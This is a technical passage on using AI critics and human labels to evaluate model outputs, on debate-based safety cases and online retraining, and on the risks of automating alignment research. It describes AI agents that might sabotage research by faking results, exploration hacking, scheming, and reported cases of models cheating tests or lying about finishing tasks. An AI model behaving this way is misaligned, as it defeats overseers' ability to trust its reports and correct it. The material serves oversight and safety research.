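### Splitting a budget between scores and labels

A fixed budget can buy many scores and few labels or the reverse. Landesberg and Narayan use a related method that learns from the labels how to convert each critic score into an expected human judgment. They approximate the variance of the final estimate as

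*V* = *σ*²_eval/*n* + *σ*²_cal/*m*

where *n* is now the number of scored outputs and *m* the number of labelled ones. The first term is the uncertainty from scoring a limited sample, and the second is the uncertainty about the critic's errors. If a score costs *c_S* and a label costs *c_Y*, the budget is *c_S* *n* + *c_Y* *m*.

At the best split, the last dollar spent on scores reduces the variance by as much as the last dollar spent on labels:

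*σ*²_eval/(*c_S* *n*²) = *σ*²_cal/(*c_Y* *m*²)

Rearranging gives the share of scored outputs that people should label:

*m*/*n* = √(*c_S*/*c_Y*) × √(*σ*²_cal/*σ*²_eval)

Because of the square root, labels that cost four times as much call for half as many labels per score, not a quarter.

A team can use the same condition to test its current split. At the optimum, the share of the variance that comes from calibration equals the share of the budget spent on labels. If the calibration share is larger, the team should buy more labels and fewer scores.

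In Landesberg and Narayan's example, a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored answers to 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5 labelled 50 of the answers in place of people. Each label cost about 16 times as much as a score. Labels took about 44% of the spending, but calibration caused about 90% of the variance. The ratio of the two variance constants is (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45, so the best share to label is √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17%. For the same money, they could have scored about 490 answers and labelled 83 of them, cutting the variance by about a quarter. They kept the 5% share because it ranked the systems well at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

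Human labels are usually much more expensive relative to scores. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score and the variance constants stayed the same, the best share would be about 2%.

One set of labels can also serve several systems. If five systems answer the same prompts and share one calibration, the best share in the example rises from 17% to 38%, because each label improves five estimates. But a critic's errors may differ from one system to the next. In a test on code, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated GPT-4o-mini as a critic using programs written by GPT-4o. The calibration still worked when GPT-4o had different instructions. But the calibrated scores overstated the pass rate by 6.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, and by 28 points for a system told to write buggy code. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labelling a small sample from each new system and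 checking that the average remaining error is close to zero.

### Buying labels where the critic is least reliable

So far, every output has had the same chance of getting a label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best such fixed rate and then the best rate for each individual output. The best fixed rate is

*p* = √( (*c_S*/*c_Y*) × *E*/(*σ*²_y − *E*) )

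where *E* is the critic's mean squared error and *σ*²_y is the variance of the human labels. For yes-or-no judgments, *E* is simply how often the critic and people disagree. In the example with 400 labels, *E* is 0.12 and *σ*²_y is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If a score costs one cent and a label costs $4, people should label 8.7% of the outputs.

If *E* is about as large as *σ*²_y or larger, the best rate is 100%, meaning that the team should ignore the critic. This happens easily when bad outputs are rare. In the previous section's example, 100 of 10,000 outputs were bad. The critic was wrong on 2.1% of outputs, but the variance of the labels was only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. The critic's scores still contain useful information, but to use it the team must give the scores less than full weight.

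Active sampling varies the human labeling rate from one output to another. The chance that an output gets a label should be proportional to the square root of the critic's expected squared error on it, capped at 100%. Suppose the critic is wrong on 4% of easy outputs and 36% of hard ones, and a quarter of outputs are hard. People should label hard outputs three times as often as easy ones. With enough time to label a tenth of all outputs, they would label 20% of the hard ones and 6.7% of the easy ones.

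Weighting each correction by the inverse of the output's chance of getting a label keeps the estimate unbiased. A critic error on an easy output therefore counts 15 times, and one on a hard output counts 5 times. Compared with labelling a tenth of each group, using these different labelling rates reduces the part of the variance caused by limited labelling by 25%.

Every output must have some chance of getting a human label, or the estimate will leave out the critic's confident mistakes. A rule for routing uncertain cases to people has a different aim and can skip the confident ones.

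Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena, a collection of questions from real users. A small model supplied the scores and a larger one the labels. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, active sampling needed about 40% of the budget required with labels alone. On a subset of only the easiest and hardest questions, it needed about 50%.

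These results relied on settings learned from earlier comparisons of other models. Without such data, a team has to label some outputs first to learn where the critic is unreliable. When Angelopoulos and colleagues did this with the first 200 outputs, the gains were smaller. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, active sampling was only slightly better than sampling at the fixed rate, partly because the critic's uncertainty estimates were poor.

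Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the approach to several critics with different costs. For each output, their method first chooses which critics to run, then sets the chance that a human labels the output, based on the error likely to remain. A single budget covers the critics and these labels, but not the labelled examples needed to set up the method.

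### Why a critic rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any correction method could save. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the true ones. If the labelled cases are a simple random sample and verdicts are yes or no, no unbiased method that treats the critic as a black box can make *n* labels worth more than

*n*/(1 − *ρ*²)

labels, however many outputs the critic scores. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit as the number of scores grows. In the example with 400 labels, *ρ*² is 0.36. Getting the margin of error down to 2 points would take about 1,540 labels without the critic and 980 with it.

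The main result is that *ρ*² is at most one half when the critic's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that are good, so the critic can cut the number of human labels by at most half. This limit applies directly to evaluating a new model with an older one. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, the older model will agree with the truth less often than the new model answers correctly.

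A critic that passed everything would agree with the truth on exactly the good outputs. Each correct flag adds one agreement and each false alarm removes one, so the condition amounts to saying that at most half of the critic's flags are correct. For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared correlation can also be written as

*ρ*² = (precision − share of bad outputs among those passed) × (recall − false alarm rate)

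If precision is at most one half, so is the first factor. The second can't exceed one, which gives the limit.

This matters in practice because the base-rate effect often pushes a critic's precision below 50%. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the critic has 31% precision and 90% recall. The formula gives *ρ*² = 0.27, so the critic saves at most 27% of the labels, even though it classifies 98% of outputs correctly.

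A critic may look accurate and still save no human labels. If 90% of outputs are good and a critic passes 90% of all outputs at random, its pass rate matches the share of good outputs and its verdicts are correct 82% of the time, but they carry no information about which outputs are good.

In experiments on two standard benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's yes-or-no verdicts made each human label worth less than two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead helped somewhat. The limit of two doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialized critic that is more accurate than the model it judges. If that critic makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each label could be worth at most eight.

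### When using the critic saves nothing

Choi and colleagues studied a different correction, which solves the pass-rate equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (*q* − *α*)/(*s* − *α*)

People label some good and some bad outputs to estimate *s* and *α*, and the critic supplies *q*. Any error in these estimates is divided by the gap *s* − *α*, so a critic that passes good and bad outputs at similar rates gives a very uncertain answer. Using the critic is cheaper than labelling a random sample only if

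(√*A* + √(*D* × *c_S*/*c_Y*))² < *θ*(1 − *θ*)

where

*A* = [*θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*α*(1 − *α*))]² / (*s* − *α*)²

*D* = *q*(1 − *q*) / (*s* − *α*)²

*A* measures the uncertainty from calibration, and *D* measures the uncertainty from the pass rate. The required precision cancels out, so it doesn't affect which method is cheaper. If *A* is at least *θ*(1 − *θ*), even a free critic saves nothing.

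Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Using a model as the critic reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs. The largest reduction was 31%, with GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, no pair reduced the number of labels. In the six pairs that did, the critic saved money only if each human label cost more than a certain amount, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. The calculation leaves out the added cost of finding enough bad outputs for calibration.

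These results are consistent with the guarantee that a well-weighted critic never does worse than labels alone, because the two methods use the labels differently. Choi and colleagues' method uses them only to learn the critic's error rates, while prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of how many outputs are good. With a 5% false alarm rate, a 40% miss rate and 80% good outputs, *A* is 0.245 and *θ*(1 − *θ*) is 0.16, so Choi and colleagues' method would need about 50% more labels than direct measurement. With the same critic, the weighted estimator would need 36% fewer labels than direct measurement. A team whose critic does not meet the break-even condition should therefore try the weighted estimator before giving up on the critic.

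### How much comes from sampling and how much from estimation

Critic scores can help a team choose which outputs to label, and they can help correct the estimate afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the two effects separately, using three datasets of human preferences and one of human judgments on 19 question-answering systems. Their starting point is a simple procedure:

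1. Sort the outputs into ten bins by critic score.
2. Label the same proportion of each bin, chosen at random.
3. Average the human labels in each bin, and weight each average by the size of the bin.

The critic's scores affect which outputs people label but don't enter the final average. Without the bins, mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and more than twice as high for at least ten of the question-answering systems.

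Liu and colleagues then added the best possible fixed linear correction within each bin, computed using all the human labels. It reduced the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Without bins, fitted corrections had reduced it by roughly 4% to 38% on the preference datasets. Correction adds little after binning because outputs in the same bin already have similar scores, which leaves little information for it to use.

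Labelling some bins more heavily than others had much larger effects. For the question-answering systems, allocating labels by the critic's apparent uncertainty had effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. The increase came from an overconfident critic. In one system's highest-scoring bin, the scores were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. This allocation rule cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, when it needed more. When Liu and colleagues made the critics' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations.

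An active method designed to tolerate poor uncertainty estimates beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the ten-bin procedure for only 4. The ten-bin procedure is the better default unless a team has evidence that its critic's uncertainty estimates are good. With very few labels, fewer bins may work better. In one dataset with four task groups, ten bins per group made 40 bins, so 100 labels left most bins with only two each.

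### A correct average does not locate the bad outputs

In the example with 400 labels, the weighted estimate is that about 81.3% of the 10,000 unlabelled outputs are good, so about 1,870 are bad. The critic flagged 1,400 outputs. Judging by the labelled sample, about 1,050 of those are bad, and so are about 820 of the 8,600 it passed. The estimate doesn't identify those 820, because it only lowers the average by a few points and doesn't change the critic's verdict on any output.

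Landesberg and Narayan point out that a calibrated average can be right because errors cancel. Suppose the critic overstates quality by 20 points on database changes, which make up a fifth of the work, and is accurate on everything else. It then overstates average quality by 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from every score corrects the average, but still overstates the quality of database changes by 16 points and understates the rest by 4. A team that needs a reliable figure for database changes has to label enough of them to estimate their quality separately.

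Even the average depends on random sampling. If people label 200 of 8,000 outputs and accept 160, we can conclude from those labels alone only that between 2% and 99.5% of all the outputs are good. Choi and colleagues derive such bounds by assuming first that every unlabelled output is bad and then that every one is good. Random selection makes an estimate near 80% credible, but it doesn't show whether any particular unlabelled output is good.

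Reviewers also catch fewer errors when they label random outputs than when they review flagged ones. In the example, they found 80 bad outputs among 400 random ones, but would have found about 300 among 400 flagged ones.

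## Theory: when errors can be corrected after the fact

Retraining a model on judgments that arrive late improves only its later outputs, so the model must not be able to do much damage in the meantime. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise version of this condition in 2021. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on it to argue that developers could safely use a slightly superhuman research agent.

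### The low-stakes argument

A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. What matters is then the model's average behaviour over a long period. The argument that retraining is enough has five steps:

1. Compare the model with an aligned one, meaning an equally capable model that does what its overseers want. Let *V_t* be the expected value of the outcome if the real model makes the first *t* decisions and the aligned model makes all the later ones.
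2. The total loss from *T* decisions is *V*_0 − *V_T*, which is the sum of the losses from the single decisions. If three decisions take the expected value from $1,000 to $990, then $990 again, then $960, they lose $10, nothing and $30, or $40 in total.
3. No single decision can lose more than some amount ρ.
4. The developers keep retraining the model on the cases that actually arise. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but the new cases enter its training data and it adapts. The developers don't have to foresee the change, and it costs at most ρ for each decision that the model makes before adapting.
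5. For some learning problems, there are proofs that repeated small corrections keep the total loss growing in proportion to √*T* instead of *T*. The average loss per decision then shrinks over time.

The total loss is then at most of order

ρ*k*√*T*

where *k* is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Dividing by *T* gives a bound on the average loss per decision, ρ*k*/√*T*. The table shows this average when one decision can lose at most $50 and the constant is 1.

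| Number of decisions | Retraining delay of 100 decisions | Retraining delay of 200 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 million | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 4 million | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Doubling the delay doubles the bound on the average loss, and it then takes four times as many decisions to bring the bound back down. The first row is uninformative because no decision can lose more than $50. With a constant of 1, the bound falls below $50 only after *k*² decisions, which is 10,000 for the shorter delay and 40,000 for the longer one.

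A single change of inputs shows the effect of delay more clearly. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice format, and a model misreads every new invoice until its next retraining. If each error costs $50, a delay of 100 invoices costs up to $5,000, and a delay of 200 up to $10,000.

The proofs in step 5 require a convex loss, which means training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so for them the bound is a plausible target but hasn't been proven. The argument also assumes that retraining happens. If an agent corrupts its training data or disables retraining, the correction never happens, even if the act does no direct damage.

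The bound assumes a perfect training signal too. Buhl and colleagues give a version for an imperfect one:

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

Here ε′ is the share of decisions the model still gets wrong after training has reduced errors as far as it can. If ε′ is 1%, the second term adds $0.50 per decision in the example, however long the system runs. Retraining more often doesn't reduce it. If a critic supplies the training signal, its systematic mistakes add to this term, and only better feedback can remove them. A later section covers experiments on refreshing critics with new feedback.

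### When a single mistake is too many

Averages are the wrong measure if a single mistake can be catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially learn by trying everything. They study a problem where the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall chance is the product of the payoffs. With a 99.9% chance per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is about 37%.

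Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough that an algorithm could learn it in a setting where mistakes are harmless, both the rate of questions and the loss compared with the mentor fall toward zero over time. In an AI pipeline, a human reviewer could act as the mentor, reviewing fewer dangerous actions as the agent learns.

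Average loss could decline extremely slowly. The loss bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) grows with the number of decisions raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average loss takes about four million times as many decisions. The result supports asking for help before irreversible actions, but it doesn't establish how soon a team can stop asking.

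The same paper criticises guarantees that compare an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful under such a guarantee, because all its actions are equivalent from then on. The low-stakes bound avoids this by comparing the agent with one that was aligned from the start, so entering Hell produces an enormous ρ. A team that scores its agent only on what has happened since the last retraining would miss this kind of failure.

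### Online training in a debate-based safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period (such as 12 hours), and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

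The developers train the agent through debate. In the format Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides which of the two did better. Training continues during deployment. The models debate a question about every action, such as whether it is the right next step, and the developers retrain the agent every *k* steps. An agent that starts behaving differently in deployment therefore faces the same pressure toward correct answers as in training.

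The developers check the final paper more heavily. They train a "checker" version of the model on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The checker then debates the paper *n* times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would have a 0.8% chance of passing three. The true chance is probably higher, since a model tends to repeat its errors across checks.

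The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can, so that neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out.
2. When the models play that well, at most a share ε′ of the answers are wrong. This requires judges without large systematic errors. It also requires a debate format in which nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find.
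3. Online training keeps the error rate from drifting above a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of ten per run. If errors are independent and sabotage takes 30 bad actions, fewer than one run in a million contains enough of them. If it takes ten, more than half of runs contain enough, and if it takes only one, nearly all do. An agent could also concentrate its bad actions in a few runs, since 1,000 in one run out of a hundred also averages ten per run. The fourth claim therefore requires a limit on the errors in each run as well as on the average.

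When a single error is serious, claim 4 fails by definition. Claim 3 also fails, because online training corrects an error only after it has happened, so the developers would need other evidence that the agent won't behave worse in deployment than it did in training. Claims 1 and 2 can still be true, but they only limit the average error rate. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2025 that, with the techniques then available, the argument was not strong even for low stakes.

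### Which actions have to wait for a check

When the stakes are high, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They expect this to help with claim 3 but only partly with claim 4, because some bad actions would still get through.

Holding every action would be slow, and the marginal rule from earlier gives a way to choose. Suppose a team can run the same check before an action or after it. Let *D* be the damage that nobody can undo by the time the later check has found the error and someone has made repairs, including the cost of the repairs. Checking first is worthwhile if

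*p* × *r* × *D* > *w*

where *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *r* is the check's recall and *w* is the cost of making the action wait. If one action in a thousand is bad, the check catches 80% of bad actions and waiting costs $1, then *D* has to exceed $1,250.

Suppose the agent is about to delete the old table of order records. If there is a backup and restoring the table would cost $500, the command can be checked after it runs. If there is no backup and the lost orders would cost $100,000, holding the command for review saves $80 on average and costs $1 in delay. The command is the same in both cases, so a critic needs information about the backup to decide correctly.

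Waiting for a person costs more. If each wait costs $100, holding every such command for a person isn't worthwhile, even when there is no backup. But if a critic checks the commands first and 17% of its flags are correct, holding a flagged command for a person saves about $13,600 on average. Every command that has no backup should therefore be held until the critic has checked it, and a person should decide on the ones it flags.

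This calculation suits losses that an organisation can absorb and average out. For a loss that would end the organisation or kill people, Plaut and colleagues' method of multiplying chances is a better guide. The action should then wait, even if the expected loss looks small.

### Research that lacks safe feedback

Errors can be corrected later only if somebody discovers them. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues (2026), argues that people may not discover errors in time when AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Three of the four also worked on the debate-based safety case.

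Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align the next generation of agents. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, but worry that an assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

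The argument starts from tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what can be concluded about a much stronger model from an experiment on a weak one, and combining evidence from studies that share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 6 in a million. But if all ten are wrong whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%.

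Scientists have recovered from bad judgements. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake mostly wasted effort. But developers may discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic only after they have deployed a misaligned system, when it may be too late to correct the error. This corresponds to an enormous ρ in the low-stakes bound. Training on human approval doesn't solve the problem, because the mistakes that people approve of become part of ε′.

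Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI research:

- Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that judges miss.
- Some errors will be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.
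- Agents that share weights and training data also tend to share errors.
- Agents produce a lot of research quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure and makes hidden connections between results harder to spot.
- Solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

An error in a measure is especially damaging. If an agent invents a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw carries over to every later study that optimises against that measure.

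There is some evidence that models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary research. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the claim that they will become hard to catch is a prediction.

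*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a drug on patients gives direct feedback, but a patient may die, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what matters. Work that makes AI more useful has options in between. For example, a company can train a trading agent on a virtual account, then on a real one, and lose only money if it goes wrong. Alignment research on very capable systems may have no such options.

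### How far the objection goes

*Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a more hopeful view. Experiments and formal methods can check much of alignment research, and agents could do a huge amount of this checkable work first. The results could then help automate the conceptual research that is harder to judge. This makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to decide whether the checkable results are relevant to the systems that matter.

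*Automation collapse*, a post from the same institute, explains why tests alone don't remove that decision. Suppose agents invent a training method and people judge it only by how the resulting models do in tests. People then have to supply their own reason to believe that the tests would expose an unsafe model. Alternatively, they could check the agents' reasoning, which may be hard. Either way, people still have substantial work to do, although if they rely on tests they can do much of it once, before the agents start.

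Another reply, from a commenter on the note about safe feedback, is that AI capabilities have advanced continuously, so each new model is only a little stronger than the last. Small steps make it more likely that lessons from one model apply to the next. But the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise already relies on small steps, and errors can accumulate over many of them. If each model's assessment independently had a 5% chance of a serious undetected flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw over ten generations would be about 40%.

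People may also trust AI research less once they know that it contains errors they can't find. The main harm would then be slow progress, because millions of AI papers would be no more convincing than thousands of human ones. This seems likely among careful researchers. This distrust offers less protection if developers are in a hurry to deploy, or if nobody knows how much less to trust the research.

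Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it could then design a better one. But if people can't judge the harder task, they can't directly confirm that the skill carried over. The second is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge, as debate does. Some parts will still need difficult judgement, and current methods lack a good way to recombine uncertain answers that share errors.

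They are less worried about inputs shifting between training and deployment, and they name online learning as a promising answer to that problem. So they accept the core of the low-stakes argument, but they object to relying on it where the feedback is wrong or informs a decision that can't be reversed.

Researchers can safely create some of the missing feedback. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people have solved too recently for the agents to know about. They also propose tasks that only experts can judge. Non-experts would review the agents' work with various kinds of help, and the experts' verdicts would show which kind works. This would test a review method before anyone depends on it, although the tasks may be easier than the ones that matter.

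### Placing human review by reversibility, reach and feedback

These arguments suggest three questions about any output: whether someone can undo the damage from an error, how much other work depends on the output, and how soon an error would show. The table applies these questions to some typical cases.

| Output | Can someone undo the damage? | What depends on it | When an error shows | Where to check |
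| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit to a file under version control | Yes | One change | Within days, through tests and use | Critic, afterwards |
| Deletion of a table without a backup | No | One set of records | Soon, but too late | Critic holds it, and a person decides if the critic flags it |
| Specification for 10,000 outputs | Yes, by redoing the work | Every output | Perhaps only when customers complain | Person, before the work starts |
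| Score that guides training or research | Partly | Everything optimised against it | Perhaps never | Person, before use and regularly afterwards |
| Safety assessment for a new model | Perhaps not | The model and its successors | Perhaps only in a disaster | People, before deployment |

A harmless-looking output can become expensive when a lot of work depends on it and its flaws go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose agents run 200 experiments a day at $20 each, and all of them use a flawed score. If someone notices after 30 days, the company has wasted $120,000, although no single experiment lost more than $20. If the score has a 5% chance of such a flaw and a reviewer would catch it 70% of the time, reviewing the score first saves $4,200 on average. If someone would notice the flaw within a day anyway, the review saves at most $140 on average and may not be worth a person's time.

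The right fix also depends on whether feedback is slow or wrong. If errors show up slowly but people can recognise them when they look, a team can get faster feedback by having people label a random sample of outputs every week. If people approve of the errors, more labels won't help because they will repeat the same mistake. The team then needs different evidence, such as an experiment whose result doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion.

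An organisation can also change the three answers instead of adding reviewers. In the deleted-table example, a backup cuts the permanent damage from $100,000 to $500, so the command no longer has to wait. Resetting the datacentre after each run limits how far an error can reach, and retraining more often shortens the time it has to spread. None of these measures makes a safety assessment easier to judge, so the human time they free up is best spent on those assessments.

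## Experiments on training critics and keeping them up to date

Training a specialised critic takes labelled examples, and may take more each time the work changes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports an early test by OpenAI of what such training achieves. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's code, quotes suspicious passages and comments on each one.

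### CriticGPT and planted bugs

To train a critic on human feedback, people have to judge its critiques, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. Contractors who compared critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code often disagreed about which was better. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant bugs, so that raters knew at least one problem a good critique should mention. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

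1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and describes it as if they had found it in code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. They also rate whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes invented bugs and trivial complaints.
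4. A reward model, which is a model that outputs a score, learns to predict the overall rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic to write critiques that score highly.

Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. In use, CriticGPT relies on a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest score, which is its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it quotes. With a bigger bonus, the chosen critiques identify more real bugs but also include more invented ones, so the bonus works like the threshold on a simpler critic.

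Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. On planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more bugs than the paid reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved. They were typical of the people who label ChatGPT's training data, and McAleese and colleagues think better reviewers could beat the critics.

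By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on planted bugs.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the wrong ones. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. Contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons.

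### Transfer beyond the training tasks

Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to find than natural ones, and contractors planted some types more often than others. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search procedure, it could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs.

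McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

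This shows that a critic trained on code can direct people to real errors in other kinds of work, and that they find about four times as many per review. It provides little evidence about recall, because people reviewed only the answers that the critic flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, finding serious problems in 24% of those would amount to 6% of all answers, no more than the second annotator found unaided. Reading a critique may also persuade a reviewer to mark an answer down. Nobody ran a general critic on the same data, so the test can't show that training on code helped.

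Transfer failed on hard programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find ones that passed but gave the critic only one attempt at each, so it may have had too little computation.

How a critic is trained can affect how well it judges unfamiliar tasks, even if it makes little difference on familiar ones. *VERITAS* (2025) trained two small critics to score image-and-text data, one by imitating example judgments and the other by reinforcement learning. The table gives the correlation between each critic's scores and human ratings on data from the training sources and on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated shapes.

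| Critic | Familiar data | CLEVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained by imitation | 0.689 | 0.312 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.724 | 0.628 |

The squared correlation, which limits the share of human labels a critic can save, falls from 47% on familiar data to 10% on unfamiliar data for the critic trained by imitation, and from 52% to 39% for the other critic. A team that tested both only on familiar data would have had little reason to prefer one.

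A critic may also have to check the same kind of task for a different model. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) used outputs from GPT-4.1 to learn small programs that check answers, then applied them to other models' outputs. The programs often transferred well, improving F1 (which combines precision and recall) by up to 54.4 points. But some transferred only weakly, and a few brought no gain or made results slightly worse. A critic is therefore worth testing again when a pipeline changes models, even if the task stays the same.

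### Over-optimisation against a fixed critic

A critic is most likely to fail when its scores are used to train the model it checks. The model improves at first, but eventually it learns to produce outputs that the critic overrates. The critic's scores then keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether new labels solve this. In each of four rounds, a large reward model stood in for human raters and compared pairs of the generator's latest answers to 1,000 instructions. These comparisons trained a much smaller critic, which then trained the generator. Most results are averages over eight runs.

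With only one round of training, the simulated human score collapsed to negative values once the generator's behaviour moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds it stayed positive, even when the critic learned only from the newest comparisons. The critic trained on the same number of labels in both cases, so fresh labels help even without a larger training set. Training on all the old labels as well worked better still. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

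When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest generator each round, updating the critic did not rescue it from severe over-optimisation. The most robust choice was to restart from the original generator with the new critic, which requires extra computation but no extra labels. The models were all very small, with 410 million parameters in the generator and 70 or 160 million in the critics, and the experiments used a simulated rater, which is more consistent than human raters.

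### Updating a proxy with written feedback

Ye and Benton tested how far written feedback can stretch a small number of expert judgments. They first trained a model directly on an expert's scores to find the best achievable result. The gap between this result and the starting model is the yardstick for the cheaper methods, which work as follows:

1. Train the model against a proxy reward from a weak critic.
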